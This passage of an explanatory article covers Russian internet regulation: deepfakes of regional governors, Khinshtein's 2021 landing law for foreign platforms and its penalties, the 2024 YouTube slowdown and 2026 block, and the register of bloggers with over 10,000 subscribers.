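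Some of the growth may also come from better detection. Dialog Regions says it trained its models more than 70 times in two years, and a better detector finds more fakes even if their number stays the same. Better detection seems unlikely to explain a rise from 84 to 627 in a single year, particularly as video tools were becoming cheaper and easier to use. Deciding which fakes are socially or politically dangerous is also a matter of judgement. Politics and the security services were the leading targets in early 2026, with 45.4% of the total, and an organization close to the authorities decides what is dangerous to them.

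Regional governors have become common subjects of deepfakes. Dialog Regions found five in Amur Oblast, in the Far East, in the first half of 2026, and four of them showed the governor, Vasily Orlov. The Vladimir authorities warned of a video in which their governor, Alexander Avdeev, appeared to discuss a drone attack on another region, according to Говорит Москва's *Власти Владимирской области предупредили о публикации в интернете дипфейков* (2026).

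Российская газета reported in July 2026 that fraudsters in Sverdlovsk Oblast had emailed people an invitation to a video conference with the governor, Denis Pasler, where a likeness of him spoke of "inspections" and asked for personal data. Officials told residents that Pasler never holds online receptions and announces his live broadcasts in advance. That advice works however good the fake is and doesn't depend on the fraudster's cooperation.

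There are no known public reports of a deepfake of Khinshtein, although he governs a border region and posts constantly. The deepfake example in the Dialog Regions slides shows a supposed resident of the city of Kursk harshly criticizing the authorities on the state news channel Rossiya 24.

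## Laws on foreign platforms and bloggers

Khinshtein's record is much clearer on foreign platforms than on AI because he helped write a law about them. Federal Law No. 236-FZ of 1 July 2021, the "landing law", requires large foreign internet companies to open an office in Russia. It serves the policy aim of technological sovereignty, under which Russia should depend on technology and platforms under its own legal and practical control. The "sovereign" models in the 2026 AI law serve the same aim by favouring Russian products, while the landing law is meant to make foreign ones comply.

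### How the landing law works

The landing law covers a foreign service if more than 500,000 people in Russia use it in a day and it meets at least one of four other conditions: it offers material in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, carries advertising aimed at consumers in Russia, processes information about users there, or receives money from Russian people or companies. Almost any app with user accounts processes information about its users, so in practice coverage depends on how many people in Russia use the service each day.

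Roskomnadzor itself looks for services that meet the conditions, so a company can't avoid the law by keeping quiet. It asks each service's hosting provider who owns the service, and the provider has three working days to answer. If the owner is foreign, Roskomnadzor adds the company to a public list. It can also list hosting providers, advertising networks and messaging services, which it selects using a government-approved method.

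The Brazilian company must then put a complaint form for Russian citizens and organizations in its app, install one of several user-counting programs that Roskomnadzor offers, and open an account on the agency's website. An official document counts as received as soon as it arrives in that account, so the company can't later claim that it never saw a demand.

Since 1 January 2022, the company has also needed a branch, a representative office or a subsidiary in Russia. This office must handle complaints, represent the company in court, carry out the orders of courts and state agencies, and restrict or delete illegal material. Alexander Zhuravlyov, a lawyer who also worked on the law, explained the requirement in Interfax's *Co-author of grounding law Alexander Zhuravlyov* (2022). Russia has almost no agreements that would help it collect fines abroad for banned content or breaches of personal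 data law. A company could therefore ignore such fines unless it had property in Russia to lose, such as an office.

If the Brazilian company does nothing, Roskomnadzor can order search engines to warn users that the company is breaking Russian law. Roskomnadzor can also ban advertising for the app or in it, and stop payments to the company. Banks must then refuse the transfers, and Roskomnadzor may arrange test purchases to check whether money still gets through.

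Thirty days after sending the company its decision, Roskomnadzor can also impose harsher penalties: removing the app from search results, forbidding the company to collect Russians' personal data or receive it from Russia, partially restricting access to the app, and finally blocking it. "Partial restriction" is the closest the law comes to mentioning a slowdown, which means deliberately making a website load more slowly.

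The penalties get heavier down the list, but Roskomnadzor can impose several together, and the type of offence determines which ones are available. A company that fails to delete illegal material faces every penalty except partial restriction and blocking. A company that keeps Russians' personal data only on foreign servers can face any of the eight penalties immediately, without a 30-day wait.

### Monopolies and the opposition

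Khinshtein argued that large IT companies "abuse their monopoly position by violating the requirements of our legislation", according to WN Hub's *Large foreign IT companies will be obliged to open branches in Russia*. His examples were child pornography, suicide, drugs, terrorism and extremism. He pointed to a similar law in Turkey and said that his own would put economic pressure on the companies without hindering Russian users.

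The complaint about lawbreaking had some merit, since Russia struggled to collect its fines. But the complaint about monopoly doesn't fit the law he wrote, which gives the Brazilian app the same duties as YouTube even though it reaches fewer than one Russian in 200. The law's stated purpose, equal conditions for Russian and foreign companies, is a better justification for such a low threshold.

His promise to users was also hard to reconcile with a list of penalties that ends with blocking. On 18 May 2021, TASS asked him whether companies without a local office might lose the right to accept new Russian users if they stored personal data abroad. "In theory, yes," he replied, according to TASS's *Russia may ban foreign IT giants without local offices*. He also thought the law would probably not apply to gaming services, but the final text does not exempt them.

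When the bill reached the Duma three days later, The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Force Tech Giants to Set Up Local Offices* reported that critics of the Kremlin feared its real aim was to silence the opposition. They had reason to fear this, because in January the authorities had accused foreign social networks of meddling in Russian affairs by leaving up calls to protest for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In March, Roskomnadzor had slowed down Twitter, citing posts about child pornography, drugs and suicide.

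The law Khinshtein helped to write doesn't distinguish drug advertisements from political speech, though he may have sincerely wanted to get rid of the advertisements. It obliges companies to follow Russian law, whatever that law forbids at the time. From March 2022 Russian law forbade "fake news" about the army, and any company with a Moscow office would have had to help enforce the ban. Google and Apple had already removed Navalny's voting app in 2021 under pressure from the Russian government, according to DFRLab's *How Russia throttled YouTube for domestic audiences* (2025).

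The Duma passed the bill, which Putin had demanded, on 17 June, less than four weeks after receiving it. Khinshtein, who co-wrote it, had said in May that the hurry was because Putin wanted the law adopted as soon as possible.

### What the companies did

By December 2021 Russia had told 13 companies to comply, according to Gorodissky & Partners' *Russia demands 13 IT giants to obey new onshoring law* (2021). Two months later Zhuravlyov said many had begun to do so, naming Likee, Viber, Apple, Spotify, TikTok and Twitter. Google and Meta were holding back, but he thought it was "only a matter of time" before they opened offices under the law. He was defending his own work, and a company could "start to comply" just by opening an account with Roskomnadzor. He did not say how many companies had met every requirement.

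Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks after that interview. In March 2022 it blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, according to Mikhail Klimarev, director of the non-profit Society for the Protection of the Internet, in *Throttling YouTube in Russia*. Twitter was blocked despite any steps it had taken to comply with the landing law.

Google had a subsidiary in Russia but had not registered it as its office under the new law. The authorities seized the subsidiary's bank account, and it filed for bankruptcy later in 2022. Zhuravlyov had described this kind of leverage. Russia used it so forcefully that it lost the office, and any foreign company still considering opening one could see the risk.

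Roskomnadzor also banned advertising for Google's products and made search engines put warnings on YouTube links, two of the landing law's milder penalties. But YouTube itself stayed accessible. DFRLab attributes this mainly to the site's popularity, with estimates of more than 90 million Russian users, and to the lack of a good replacement. Rutube, owned by the state gas company Gazprom, had about 3 million users in 2021. Putin said that year that foreign platforms would "behave differently" once they saw an alternative.

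### The YouTube slowdown

On 12 July 2024 the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom warned that YouTube might load slowly for customers of every Russian operator. It blamed overloaded Google equipment, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Starts Thwarting YouTube Speeds* (2024). Google had placed servers inside Russian providers' networks to keep copies of popular videos close to viewers, but reportedly stopped supporting them in 2022.

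Khinshtein gave a very different explanation on Telegram on 25 July. He wrote that YouTube would load up to 40% more slowly on desktop computers by the end of that week, and up to 70% more slowly by the end of the next. Meduza's *Russia to deliberately slow down YouTube to punish Google* (2024) quotes him calling this a "forced step" against a company that thought it could break Russian law "with impunity". He said the slowdown came in summer because most people were on holiday and watching on their phones, which it would not affect, while YouTube would still see that the state had moved on to "concrete steps".

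Khinshtein was the first Russian official to confirm publicly that the state was involved in slowing YouTube, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. The Record's *Russia admits to slowing YouTube speeds for refusing to comply with ‘legislation’* reported that he complained mainly that YouTube kept deleting the channels of Russian bloggers, journalists and artists whose views differed from "the Western point of view". YouTube had blocked Russian state-funded media worldwide in March 2022, under a policy against denying or trivializing well-documented violence.

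According to bne IntelliNews' *YouTube speeds in Russia to drop by 70%* (2024), he wrote the next day that the 70% drop he had predicted would happen because data centres were about to stop working with Google, and that Google had been paying for its Russian servers through "grey and semi-criminal schemes". The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, quotes him as adding that the data centres' managers had "wisely decided" on August because it would inconvenience the fewest people.

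The two posts are hard to reconcile. If the data centres decided by themselves to end illegal payments, the state took no concrete step, but if the state told them to, Google's neglect was not the cause. Khinshtein had probably admitted too much in the first post, though there is no direct evidence that anyone told him to correct it.

Khinshtein's conditions for restoring YouTube's speed were that Google build data centres in Russia, open an office there, obey Roskomnadzor and restore the deleted channels, according to Interfax's *Declining quality of YouTube traffic will affect advertisers* (2024). Google also had to pay Russian data centres legally or persuade the United States to lift its sanctions on the equipment. Google could have restored the channels, but it could not lift the sanctions, and Russia had already seized the bank account of its last office.

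### Old servers or deliberate throttling?

Roskomnadzor also attributed the slowdown to Google not upgrading its servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google to blame for slower YouTube speeds in Russia says senior lawmaker* (2024). YouTube told the newspaper Kommersant that the slowdown was not "the result of any technical problems or actions" on its side.

The servers were getting old, and Klimarev told The Insider that many were near the end of their working lives. But old equipment fails gradually and in different places at different times. DFRLab reports that an association of more than 200 local operators complained that customers who could watch YouTube on mobile networks but not on their home connections were blaming their home providers. Worn-out servers are very unlikely to have disrupted home connections across the country in the very weeks a politician had named, while leaving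 mobile connections unaffected.

Deliberate throttling easily explains this pattern. Roskomnadzor controls filtering devices inside the operators' networks. Most internet traffic is encrypted, but a user's device normally sends the name of the site it is connecting to in unencrypted form. When a filter detects YouTube's name, it can slow the connection until videos no longer play.

The landing law lets Roskomnadzor use these same devices for partial restriction, so The Insider is not quite right that Russia has no legal framework for slowing websites in this way. However, the agency must publish such a decision within three working days, and no published decision on YouTube's speed has come to light.

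A slowdown also had a practical advantage over a block. Operators told Klimarev that YouTube made up 25% to 45% of their traffic, and three-quarters of that came from the servers inside Russia. If a block had made everyone switch to VPNs, which hide the sites a user visits by routing the connection through another server, operators would have had to bring the same videos in from abroad. That could have made the whole Russian internet slower and more expensive.

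Khinshtein correctly predicted that YouTube would slow down, and he was roughly right about when. By 3 August most desktop browsers had stopped loading high-quality video, and five days later many users could not open YouTube at all. By mid-September the average wait for a video on a home connection had risen from 1.21 to 11.01 seconds, www1.ru reported. The wait on phones had also grown by a factor of 2.5, so he was wrong to say that mobile users would notice nothing.

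YouTube traffic from Russia was still growing in early August, but by 23 December it had fallen to about a fifth of its level before the slowdown, according to Current Time's *YouTube Practically ‘Blocked’ In Russia, Expert Says, As Traffic Plummets*. That estimate comes from Klimarev, who opposes the restrictions, but he took it from Google's traffic data.

Khinshtein clearly knew about the YouTube slowdown in advance, but the filtering devices belonged to Roskomnadzor, not his committee. The committee had no agreed position. Gorelkin, his deputy on the committee, blamed the slowdown on Google's failure to maintain its servers and saw no point in speeding up YouTube's decline, because he preferred Russian viewers to move to domestic platforms naturally. The Kremlin denied any plan to restrict YouTube. It is still unclear who decided to slow YouTube down.

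The press freedom group CPJ called the slowdown a form of censorship in *Russia’s YouTube slow down another blow to independent reporting* (2024), because exiled Russian media depended on YouTube to reach people in Russia. Khinshtein had assured viewers of "artistic or educational content", but not news viewers, that they would only have to wait a little longer.

### YouTube in late 2026

His assurance that YouTube would remain accessible held for about a year and a half. In February 2026 Roskomnadzor removed YouTube's domain from the DNS servers it controls, which translate site names into the numerical addresses computers use. Since then nobody in Russia has been able to open YouTube without a VPN, according to The Moscow Times' *Россияне вопреки блокировкам стали на четверть больше смотреть YouTube* (2026).

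Many people use a VPN to watch YouTube. In July 2026, Kommersant put YouTube's daily audience at 22.4 million, against 42 million for VK Video, its main Russian rival. *The End of a Golden Era* (Marin, 2025) put the figures at 33 million and 41 million over the New Year holidays of 2025. YouTube's remaining viewers spent an average of 99 minutes a day on it in the first half of 2026, up 24%. That increase may partly reflect the loss of occasional viewers, who are less likely to bother with a VPN.

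Russia now has the domestic alternative to YouTube that Putin wanted, VK Video, which is under Russian legal control. The YouTube slowdown has been more effective at moving viewers than at making the platform comply. Google has shown no sign of meeting Khinshtein's conditions, and millions of Russians now watch through VPNs, which the state finds harder to monitor.

### The register of bloggers

On 30 July 2024, five days after Khinshtein's first post about YouTube, the Duma passed a rule requiring anyone in Russia with more than 10,000 subscribers on a social network to register with Roskomnadzor. Khinshtein explained on Telegram that those who don't register may not carry advertising or accept donations, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Social media platforms to hand over user data in Russian crackdown*.

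The rule avoids the landing law's main weakness, which is that a foreign company can refuse to open an office in Russia. A blogger who lives in Samara and sells advertising to Russian shops is already within reach of the Russian authorities. Like the landing law, the rule applies financial pressure, since losing advertisers and donors hurts a channel long before anyone blocks it.

An applicant gives Roskomnadzor the names of the social network and the page, and a link to the page. The agency assigns the application a number, which the blogger must display on the page or pass to the social network. This shows that the applicant controls the page. It also connects the channel to a person, and some people have good reason to write anonymously. A nurse who runs a popular channel about conditions in her hospital must either tell the regulator who she is or give up the income that funds it.

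Khinshtein defended the rule as part of "the fight against the spread of false information". A register makes it easier to find the author of a false story, but Roskomnadzor checks the page and the number of subscribers, not whether the posts are true. Someone who spreads lies for political reasons, or whose sponsor pays in secret, can do without advertising and donations, so the rule puts the most pressure on people who make an honest living from their channels.

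Staying off the register doesn't guarantee anonymity either. The same day, the Duma approved another amendment, which requires social networks with more than 500,000 daily users to give user data to Roskomnadzor and the FSB, the security service, on request, so the nurse could lose her income and still be identified. The rule is easiest to enforce against networks with staff and servers in Russia, so an anonymous author is probably safer on a foreign platform that ignores Russian demands.

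By November 2026 Roskomnadzor had approved more than 238,000 applications, according to Moskva News Agency's *Более 5 тыс. заявлений блогеров-десятитысячников одобрил Роскомнадзор в октябре* (2026). Many bloggers evidently registered to protect their income. The total doesn't show how many people have registered, because one blogger may run several pages. It also doesn't show how many large channels remain unregistered.

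In the first half of 2026, Roskomnadzor approved over 31,000 applications from bloggers and refused over 53,000, according to Moskva News Agency's *РКН одобрил более 31 тыс. заявлений блогеров-десятитысячников за полгода* (2026). The main reasons the regulator gives are a missing application number, a wrong link or name, and an audience below 10,000. If that account is accurate, most refusals come from mistakes that applicants can correct or from people who never had to register.
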